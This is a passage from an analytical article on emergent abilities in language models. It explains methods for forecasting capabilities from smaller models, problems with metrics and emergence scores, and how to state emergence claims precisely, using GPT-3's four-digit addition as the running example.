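Hu and colleagues also proved that multi-step problems cannot account for the acceleration, although a long chain of steps can explain why success comes late. If success on each step follows the law, success on the whole chain falls behind the law's prediction as models grow, because the slowest-improving step increasingly determines the result. They suggest instead that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which starts out weaker but improves faster. Their formula for this fits the curves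 better, though it has four adjustable parameters to the original law's two.

PassUntil works only for tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds. On multiple-choice questions, lucky guesses can hide small improvements.

### Where the wrong options come in

Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast for another reason, which Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, identified by following the calculation of accuracy step by step:

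1. The model assigns a log-probability to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could write.
2. Exponentiating gives the probability of that text.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. Checking whether the correct option has the largest share gives the accuracy.

The study covered five model families and twelve benchmarks, and measured the correlation between each question's score and training compute after each step. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation for log-probability was above 0.75 on about 90 percent of the questions. Exponentiating did not change the rank correlations, because it preserves the order of the scores. After the third step, only about 40 percent of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. The last step reduced the correlations further.

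The wrong options enter at the third step. Here is an invented question on which a larger model gives the correct option twice as much probability and yet does worse:

| Model | Correct option | Wrong options | Correct option's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.005 | 50% | 1 |
| Larger | 0.04 | 0.06, 0.01, 0.01 | 33% | 0 |

The larger model may have learned what a plausible answer looks like before learning which one is right. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of correct and incorrect options usually rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong ones varied by many orders of magnitude.

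The biggest drop in predictability comes before any all-or-nothing scoring is applied. The correct option's share of the probability is a graded metric, yet it tracks compute much less closely than log-probability does. The Brier score, which had removed LaMDA's jumps in the 2023 paper, did not improve predictability either. A graded metric can therefore smooth out a jump and still be hard to predict.

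A correlation on single questions is not a forecast, however, and most forecasters want to predict the average over a whole benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations need not cancel in that average, because when probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close to overtaking the correct one. They propose predicting the probability of each wrong option on each question, but leave open whether this is possible.

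### Loss as a surrogate

The most widely used surrogate is the loss on ordinary text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often this loss has a simple relation to task scores, using 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores followed a straight line, after a suitable transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then rose sharply.

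The 39 percent figure applies to one kind of formula and one collection of tasks. An S-shaped curve, for instance, may follow a regular law even though it is very hard to extrapolate from its flat part. The results also changed with the set-up. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that offered more answer choices. BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, appeared to have no trend in a set of models that covered too narrow a range of losses.

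The text used to measure the loss also matters. On a test of conversational question answering, Lourie and colleagues found that one training corpus looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. A surrogate metric must therefore be specified as fully as the metric it is supposed to predict.

Loss is a better guide to scores when the comparison is narrow. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), on every task, models with 14 million to 600 million parameters all fell on a single curve relating loss to score. The curve was fitted to existing results and did not forecast new ones, but it shows how close the relation can be.

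Task scores can also get worse as training loss falls. The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes three versions of a second stage of training. From the first version to the third, the final training loss fell and the task scores got worse, so choosing the version with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the one with the worst scores. The developers suspect a mismatch between the training text and the tasks.

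Forecasting the loss itself is not straightforward either. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. They saw no scaling law when they tried only four combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each scale, but obtained an accurate one with 256. They are optimistic about using small experiments to compare designs, but warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

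### Forecasting the score directly

If each step adds error, it may be better to leave out the surrogate. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this at Apple with a formula that relates accuracy *Q* directly to training compute *C*:

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^*α*

For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0. They fitted *A* and *α* separately for each of twelve benchmarks, using models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations, and forecast the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. By benchmark, it ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They report that this direct method extrapolated better than forecasting a surrogate first.

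So extrapolating the same all-or-nothing metric does work for these benchmarks. However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula only to models that scored at least five points above chance, so they can forecast how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not when it will appear.

The best-known forecast of this kind has the same limit. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval from models trained with a thousandth of the compute by extrapolating the average logarithm of the pass rate. This metric is graded, but a forecaster can calculate it only if the smaller models sometimes pass.

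### Forecasting before the first success

People who worry about a dangerous ability want a warning while every existing model still fails. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to provide one by training small models on the task itself. They described the score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0) + *B*

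*B* is the score on the flat part, *A* is the slope after the bend, and *E* is the loss at which the bend occurs. Fine-tuning moved the bend to weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moved it further. Snell and colleagues measured this shift for different amounts of data, fitted a curve to it, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They used the extended curve to forecast where the bend would occur without fine-tuning.

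They fitted the curve to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss at the bend. The method could forecast ahead by a factor of 4.3 in compute for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a test of grammatical judgment and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

Under the early scaling law, reducing the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 takes about twice as many parameters, so a forecast that is off by the full margin of 0.1 could be wrong by a factor of two in model size. That is a large error for a method used to forecast ahead by a factor of two to four, though many of the errors were much smaller than 0.1.

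Snell and colleagues also tried a probability-based graded metric on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and the scores still jumped. Fine-tuning thus gave a forecast where this metric had not removed the jump.

They then made a forecast for APPS, a hard programming benchmark. Even the largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 percent of the problems. They estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on.

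In November 2026, a method that changes the task instead of the model reached much further ahead. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, gave small models help with each problem, for example by showing them the beginning of a worked solution or a copy with some words hidden. In a third version, a stronger model influenced the choice of each token. They found that accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help and that help could largely stand in for compute. In their formula, accuracy is an S-shaped function of

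*β*₁*C* + *β*₂*H* + *β*₃

where *C* is now the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, and the three *β*s are fitted numbers. Suppose that revealing another quarter of the solution raises the score as much as ten times the compute would. A small model that sees three quarters of the solution then shows how a model with a thousand times the compute would do without help.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations and used it to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³. The model scored 25.9 percent. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that score, while a standard curve fitted to the unaided scores missed by 13 points. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for the standard method.

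If accuracy with hints counts as a surrogate, GSM8K now passes the surrogate test for this model family, with a thousandfold range. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model to help the weak ones. The forecast for the 10²³ model used a stronger model, and there may not be one for an ability that no existing model has. The main comparison also leaves out benchmarks on which every model in a family scored zero, because predicting zero there is trivial, but a forecaster might have raised a false alarm on those benchmarks.

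Neither method depends on partial credit. Snell and colleagues changed the model, and Van Adrichem and colleagues changed the task. Hu and colleagues changed only the number of attempts, using models that succeeded very rarely. As Schaeffer and colleagues had argued in 2023, small models did contain information about how larger models would perform. Graded metrics were only one way to extract it, though, and they did not work very well on multiple-choice tests.

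A smooth surrogate metric can show small models improving while their ordinary scores stay at zero, and a steady trend is easier to extrapolate than a flat line. The forecaster still has to know what surrogate value corresponds to success and have some reason to think the trend will continue.

### Choosing the surrogate beforehand

Researchers have usually tested these methods on results that already existed. Snell and colleagues chose four benchmarks on which they knew the larger models had succeeded, then left those models out of the fit. Krajewski and colleagues chose their formula after noticing in preliminary work that it gave nearly straight lines. Working from known results is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it is easier than forecasting an unknown result.

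Finding a smooth surrogate that forecasts a jump is easier after the fact because there are so many to choose from. Suppose a researcher tries ten, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of giving an accurate forecast by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If the researcher reports only that one, readers learn that some smooth quantity led up to the jump, but not that anyone could have picked it in advance, which the surrogate test requires.

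*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the random seed also affects when some abilities appear during training. A forecast based only on model size can therefore give at best a probability.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint about small models, Howe (2026) addressed both problems by recording the forecasting rule before each experiment and predicting individual training runs. Howe forecast induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's previous occurrence and copying what came next. Earlier research had shown that induction depends on a simpler component that looks at the previous token. In 30 runs with identical settings, when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs acquired induction (a rank correlation of 0.977). The median warning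 time was 975 steps, about 15 percent of training.

The simple rule looked almost perfect on the first language. Howe then tried it on an artificial language in which looking at the previous token is useful on its own. In ten runs set up so that induction could not develop, the component formed anyway, and the rule wrongly predicted induction in all ten. A stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false positives in either language.

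## How to state an emergence claim precisely

Howe could count false alarms because the forecasting rule was recorded before each experiment. Most claims of emergence are much less specific. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position*, find at least four senses of "emergent properties" in research on language models, and argue that researchers should be more precise about their key terms. Krakauer and colleagues note that some studies call any ability emergent if the model wasn't explicitly trained for it, such as reasoning by analogy, whether or not small models have it too.

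An author who adopts the 2022 definition still has to specify the model family, the prompt, the scoring rule and the score that counts as success. "Four-digit addition emerges at 175 billion parameters" leaves out all of these, so two people who agree on the facts can still disagree about the claim.

### The models and their range

The definition compares smaller models with larger ones, so an emergence claim needs a lower limit on model size. Wei concedes that without one, most tasks would meet the definition trivially, because a model with one or two parameters performs at random. He credits the linguist Tal Linzen with suggesting that researchers name a particular size.

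A precise claim also states the largest model size tested. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word senses, when given one solved example. According to Wei and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. PaLM later scored above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design change the paper had proposed. The earlier evidence had shown only that models of this kind failed up to 175 billion parameters.

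If the author doesn't name a model family, a reader may test the claim on a mixture of families. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang (2025) that pooled 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But a pooled curve can be gradual even if every family in it jumps. If ten families each go from 0 to 100 percent at a different size, their average climbs in ten steps of 10 points. The study is evidence against a jump that all families make at the same size, but not against jumps within single families.

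The training data should also stay the same across the model family. Berti and colleagues report that Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found a sharp threshold in model size and another in the biographies' share of the mixture. Below a critical share, a model memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. If two models differ in both size and mixture, nobody can tell which change produced the ability.

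### Scale and the axes of the graph

"Scale" can mean parameters, data or compute, and the choice can change the threshold at which an ability emerges. In Wei and colleagues' list, above-chance performance on parts of the MMLU examination appears at 280 billion parameters for Gopher but at 70 billion for Chinchilla. Training each model took about 5 × 10²³ operations, so the fourfold difference disappears when scale is measured in compute.

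Wei has defended the usual logarithmic horizontal axis, since developers increase model size by multiplication and one of the arithmetic jumps is visible on a linear axis too. Critics also complain that a straight line on such a graph is an arbitrary standard of normal progress, and that researchers should try other curves. Wei replies that the shape is the same when both axes are logarithmic. Since accuracy is often 0, which has no logarithm, he recommends plotting the error rate instead. But that choice affects the result, as GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition (1, 8 and 80 percent) illustrate:

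| Vertical axis | Change per doubling, 6 to 13 billion parameters | Change per doubling, 13 to 175 billion | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | up 6 points | up 19 points | speeds up |
| Logarithm of accuracy | accuracy grows 6.5-fold | accuracy grows 1.8-fold | slows down |
| Logarithm of error rate | errors fall by 6 percent | errors fall by 33 percent | speeds up |

Progress near zero accuracy is hard to see on a plot of the error rate, because a tenfold rise in accuracy, from 0.1 to 1 percent, only lowers the error rate from 99.9 to 99 percent. Plotting the logarithm of accuracy makes that progress clear but compresses later gains. Schaeffer and colleagues used the logarithm for their larger test of GPT-3, and Berti and colleagues object that it makes a rise from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent look smooth. An author who claims that a curve bends therefore has to name both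 axes.

Another dispute concerns the gaps between model sizes. As Wei presents the critics' argument, adding one parameter to a model with 1,000,000 is unlikely to raise its score on a yes-or-no test from 50 to 90 percent, so every curve would be smooth if enough sizes in between were tested. Wei accepts this in theory but answers that nobody has such closely spaced models. He adds that even a smooth curve would be flat up to some size and then rise, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. With this reply, Wei gives up the claim that the change is abrupt and defends only the claim that extrapolating from smaller models fails.

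The gaps between model sizes also limit how precisely anyone can locate a threshold. The three largest GPT-3 models have 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the last step is a 13-fold increase. If the 175-billion model has an ability that the 13-billion model lacks, the ability may have appeared at 20 billion or at 150 billion. The claim should therefore be that it emerges somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters, not at 175 billion.

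### The task and the help a model gets

A task's name can be misleading. One of the GPT-3 paper's examples of four-digit addition is 9923 plus 617, where the second number has only three digits. If each number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 9,999, about 19 percent of the problems contain a number with fewer than four digits. Requiring four digits in both numbers makes the test slightly harder.

The prompt can matter much more. According to *a survey on GPT-3* (2022), the largest GPT-3 model got 25.5 percent of four-digit additions right when its prompt included solved examples, but only 4 percent without them. Rogers and Luccioni cite an evaluation of 30 language models by Liang and colleagues (2022), which found all of them sensitive to the format of the prompt and to the number and choice of examples. Because a single prompt can make a model look incapable, authors should report results for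 several.

Some claims of emergence have not held up under better elicitation, meaning better ways of getting a model to show what it can do. The 2022 list gives 68 billion parameters as the threshold for instruction following. In the experiments behind that entry, fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. But Wei and colleagues themselves report that Sanh and colleagues soon produced similar behaviour in an 11-billion-parameter model of a different design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and human raters preferred its answers to those of much larger models. These studies used different tests, so the thresholds aren't strictly comparable, but the 68 billion figure clearly applies to one training method and not to instruction following in general.

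Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work Berti and colleagues summarise, tested four model families on 22 tasks to see how much emergence depends on the examples in the prompt. Without examples, the models did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one relying on memory and the other on knowledge of grammar. Lu and colleagues concluded that the other apparent abilities came from in-context learning, the use of examples in a prompt to work out what to do.

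Berti and colleagues doubt that the finding applies to newer models, which score highly on much harder reasoning tests. Even for older models, it explains the emergent abilities but does not disprove them. The large models could do the tasks when given examples and the small ones could not, though this may be because the large models used the examples better, not because they understood each task better. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a model with examples, without them, and with instructions only, and treating the prompting method as part of what the score measures.

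*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) cites the work of Snell and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning can unlock abilities that are "present but inaccessible" in smaller models. But fine-tuning on a task may instead teach the model the ability.

*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) describes a comparison that helps to separate an ability a model already had from one it learned during fine-tuning. After each was trained on 1,000 additions, GPT-3 did much better than two smaller networks that had started from random parameters. Its earlier training on text had evidently given it something useful for addition. But after training on 10,000 additions, one of the small networks outperformed the fine-tuned GPT-3. A network with no previous knowledge can therefore learn addition from enough examples, so success after fine-tuning shows a hidden ability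 only if a network that starts from random parameters fails after training on the same examples.

### Metric, chance and test size

The choice of metric needs a reason, for example that a sum with one wrong digit is useless to the user. The metric also needs a baseline. For four-digit addition, the best strategy without seeing the problem is to answer 9,999 every time, because it is the most common sum. If the numbers are random, this is right about once in 10,000 problems.

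OpenAI tested each arithmetic task on 2,000 problems. A model that gets none of them right could have a true accuracy of up to 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which is 15 times the accuracy of the blind strategy. The author should therefore write "below 0.15 percent" and not "at chance". The largest model's score of 25.5 percent has a margin of error of about two points either way.

This margin covers only the uncertainty from which problems happened to be on the test. It does not cover the choice of prompt or the random seed in training, and Zhao and colleagues found that the seed alone can determine whether a small network succeeds. Most large models are trained only once, so their developers can't measure how much results vary between seeds, but they can report that they trained one model of each size.

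Small gains over chance need particular care. With several examples in its prompt, GPT-3 scored about 55 percent on the development set of Word in Context, where guessing gives 50. Wei and colleagues note that the advantage did not hold on the test set. On 600 yes-or-no questions, a model that only guesses will score between 46 and 54 percent about 95 times in 100. If a researcher tries ten prompts on such a model and reports only the best result, that result will typically be about 53 percent.

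### A number for jumps

To say that a curve "jumps" without bias, an author needs a criterion that does not depend on looking at the graph. The BIG-Bench developers proposed an emergence score, which Schaeffer and colleagues adopted:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the difference between one model's score and that of the next larger model. The sign is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one, and negative otherwise. The idea is that a jump produces a large overall gain even though the typical step is small.

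If five models score 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.08 and 0.80, the range is 0.79 and the squared differences between consecutive scores are 0, 0.0001, 0.0036 and 0.5184. The median of these four values is the average of the middle two, 0.00185. Its square root is 0.043, so the emergence score is 0.79/0.043, or about 18. If the five scores were evenly spaced, the emergence score would be 4, because the range would be four times the difference between consecutive scores.

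The formula gives odd results for some other curves:

| Scores, from the smallest model to the largest | Emergence score |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 4 |
| 101 evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 | 100 |
| 0, 0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.8 | 80 |
| 0, 0.001, 0, 0.001, 0.8 | 800 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8 | undefined |

A straight line with *n* steps always scores *n*, so a researcher can raise the score of a steady curve by testing more models. The next two rows describe nearly the same jump, but the small models' scores fluctuate by 0.01 in one and by 0.001 in the other. Such fluctuations shrink as the test grows, so the emergence score depends partly on the size of the test. The clearest jump, from exactly zero to 0.8, has no emergence score because the median step is zero and the formula divides by it.

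The formula also uses the models' order but not their sizes, so a 13-fold increase in parameters counts the same as a doubling. Anyone using the score must also choose a threshold for emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues counted only values above 100 as emergent, according to Berti and colleagues, who consider this too strict and point out that scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent give an emergence score of only 8.5.

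A plainer criterion is to name two performance levels and report the increase in scale needed to get from one to the other. Under the formula for exact match with an exponent of −0.5, going from 10 to 90 percent requires about 480 times as many parameters, whatever the length of the answer. Testing more models makes this estimate more accurate without inflating it, and the criterion works for a curve that starts at exactly zero. It still depends on the metric, and if no tested model falls between the two levels, the author can give only an upper limit on the increase. For example, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8 to 80 percent with at most a 13-fold increase in parameters.

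### The failed forecast and the second metric

An author who claims that nobody could have foreseen the ability has to name the forecasting method, the data it used and the accuracy it needed to reach. This is because a forecast based on hints or fine-tuned models may succeed where extrapolating the same score fails.

The author should also report at least one other metric, with its own baseline. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether progress below the threshold was absent or the first metric was too strict to show it. Better still, the author can publish the models' outputs and the probabilities they assigned to each option, so that others can rescore them, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with LaMDA's outputs.

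### Four claims under one word

People who say that an ability emerged may be making any of four claims, and a change of metric affects each of them differently.

| Claim | What the author has to specify | Could another metric refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: large models do the task and small ones do not | Models, task, prompting, metric, and the scores that count as success and failure | No, but it could show that the first metric was a poor test of the task |
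| Curve shape: the score stays flat and then climbs steeply | The same, plus both axes and a criterion for a jump | Only if the claim covers other metrics or skill in general |
| Failed prediction: the small models' results did not reveal what was coming | The forecaster's data and method, and the accuracy required | Yes, if the claim covers every method and the other metric gives a good forecast |
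| New mechanism: large models do the task in a different way inside | The mechanism, how to detect it, and which models have it | No, but it could remove the only evidence for it |

An outcome claim is the least ambitious and the closest to the 2022 wording. Better elicitation threatens it, as in the case of instruction following, but rescoring does not. Whether an ability is emergent in this sense does not depend on whether anyone has tested small models. Havlík objects to the 2022 definition by imagining researchers who have only used large models and, not knowing how small ones perform, could not identify any ability as emergent. These researchers would lack evidence, but the small models they never built would still fail.

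Claims about mechanism are the most ambitious. Barez and colleagues note that continuous metrics can test how robust a reported transition is, but that behaviour and internal mechanisms can follow different patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* states its definition of mechanistic emergence as a formula. Let *A*ₛ be the average score at scale *s* and *H*ₛ the state of some mechanism inside the model. The ability is mechanistically emergent if

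*H*ₛ → *H*∞ and *A*ₛ = Φ(*H*ₛ) + *o*(1),

and if *H*∞ is qualitatively different from the mechanism in small models. Here Φ is a function that converts the state of the mechanism into a score, and *o*(1) is an error that shrinks to zero as scale grows. In other words, the mechanism settles into a new form, and that form increasingly determines the score.

The definition, read strictly, applies only to a limit that no real model reaches, so it permits any error in the models that exist. It also doesn't specify how different a mechanism must be to count as qualitatively different. An author who applies it therefore has to state how well the mechanism predicts the score at the sizes tested.

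*From Approximation to Emergence* is more specific about evidence. Besides the experiments that disable and restore part of the network, it asks for a feature or circuit that predicts the ability and a simplified mathematical model that predicts the threshold. It says an internal measure is most convincing when it differs from the score the researcher is trying to explain. These tests are in addition to its checks on the metric, the prompts and the mix of questions.

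*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* meets several of these demands. On copying, pattern completion and two related tasks, the ability appeared abruptly during training, just as the model learned a relevant attention pattern (a rule for which earlier tokens to draw on). When the researchers transplanted the learned pattern into a copy of the model from earlier in training, that copy gained the ability too. Larger models learned the patterns earlier and in more of the training runs, but they did not necessarily use a different mechanism. This is good evidence that a new mechanism forms during training, but it does not show that large models have a mechanism that small models can never learn.

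### Four-digit addition, rewritten

"Four-digit addition emerges at 175 billion parameters" can now become four separate claims.

The outcome claim might read: "With solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 model gives the exact sum of two random numbers below 10,000 at least 20 percent of the time, and no GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters or fewer reaches 5 percent." The published score of 25.5 percent supports the first half. The second half is one interpretation of the 175-billion-parameter threshold that Wei and colleagues give, and the smaller models' scores on the same 2,000 problems would show whether it is true.

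This claim does not depend on edit distance, but it does depend on the other details. Without examples in the prompt, the largest model scores 4 percent, so the claim is false. If success means getting at least half the sums right, four-digit addition never emerged in the GPT-3 family. Schaeffer and colleagues found that small models score above chance on a larger test. This refutes the claim that small models cannot add at all, but not the claim that they stay below 5 percent.

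A claim about the curve could be: "On a logarithmic axis of parameters, exact-match accuracy gains on average less than one point per doubling from 350 million to 13 billion, and at least five points per doubling from 13 billion to 175 billion." This follows from the outcome claim by arithmetic if the 25.5 percent figure is right. It doesn't establish whether the rise between 13 billion and 175 billion was sudden, because there is no model between those sizes. The steady improvement under edit distance is a separate finding. It comes from a later test with two examples in the prompt, on the models that OpenAI offered in 2023, so it may not describe the 2020 models exactly.

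The forecasting claim can be stated as "A straight line through the exact-match scores of the models with up to 13 billion parameters predicts less than 10 percent for the largest." If the smaller models do stay below 5 percent, such a line will probably fall at least 15 points short of the largest model's true score of 25.5 percent, which would show that this one method fails. To refute the stronger claim that no method would have worked, someone would have to forecast the 25.5 percent from the smaller models alone. A smooth curve through all the sizes is not a forecast, because it is fitted to the largest model's score as well.

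The last claim is that the largest model adds four-digit numbers by a mechanism that the smaller ones lack. None of the scores can establish this, and outsiders who could only send prompts to GPT-3 could not test it by disabling or transplanting the model's internal parts. Research on open models suggests that the claim needs more detail. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, handled additions grouped by the number of digits in each number. The model did not learn a general rule, although the researchers had expected one from a model that adds well. If GPT-3 was similar, its mechanism for four-digit sums may differ from its mechanism for three-digit sums, and a claim about "addition" would not distinguish between them.

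### Is such a claim still interesting?

A critic may answer that nobody would have argued for years over any of these four sentences, since each covers only one model family, one prompt and one scoring rule. On this view, "emergent abilities" attracted attention because the phrase suggested something broader, that large models suddenly change in kind and that nobody can know what the next one will do.

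This is partly right. The short version sounded important because readers took it to make all four claims at once, and treated evidence for the outcome as evidence for the other three. If their interest depended on that confusion, they should lose it once the claim is stated precisely. Some precise claims will also be dull. For example, it isn't useful to know that a network's image reconstructions pass an error cutoff of 0.003 once the network reaches a certain size.

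But the outcome claim can matter a lot on its own. A company that wants a model to add up invoices, or a government worried about attacks on computer networks, needs to know which models can do the task and under what conditions.

Researchers can also use the qualifications in a claim to decide what to vary next. The threshold of 68 billion parameters for instruction following applied to one training method, and other researchers who changed the method got the behaviour from a model with 1.3 billion. If they had found the same threshold with several methods, they could have dropped the training method from the claim. Likewise, an author who finds the same rise in a second and third model family can stop naming the family.
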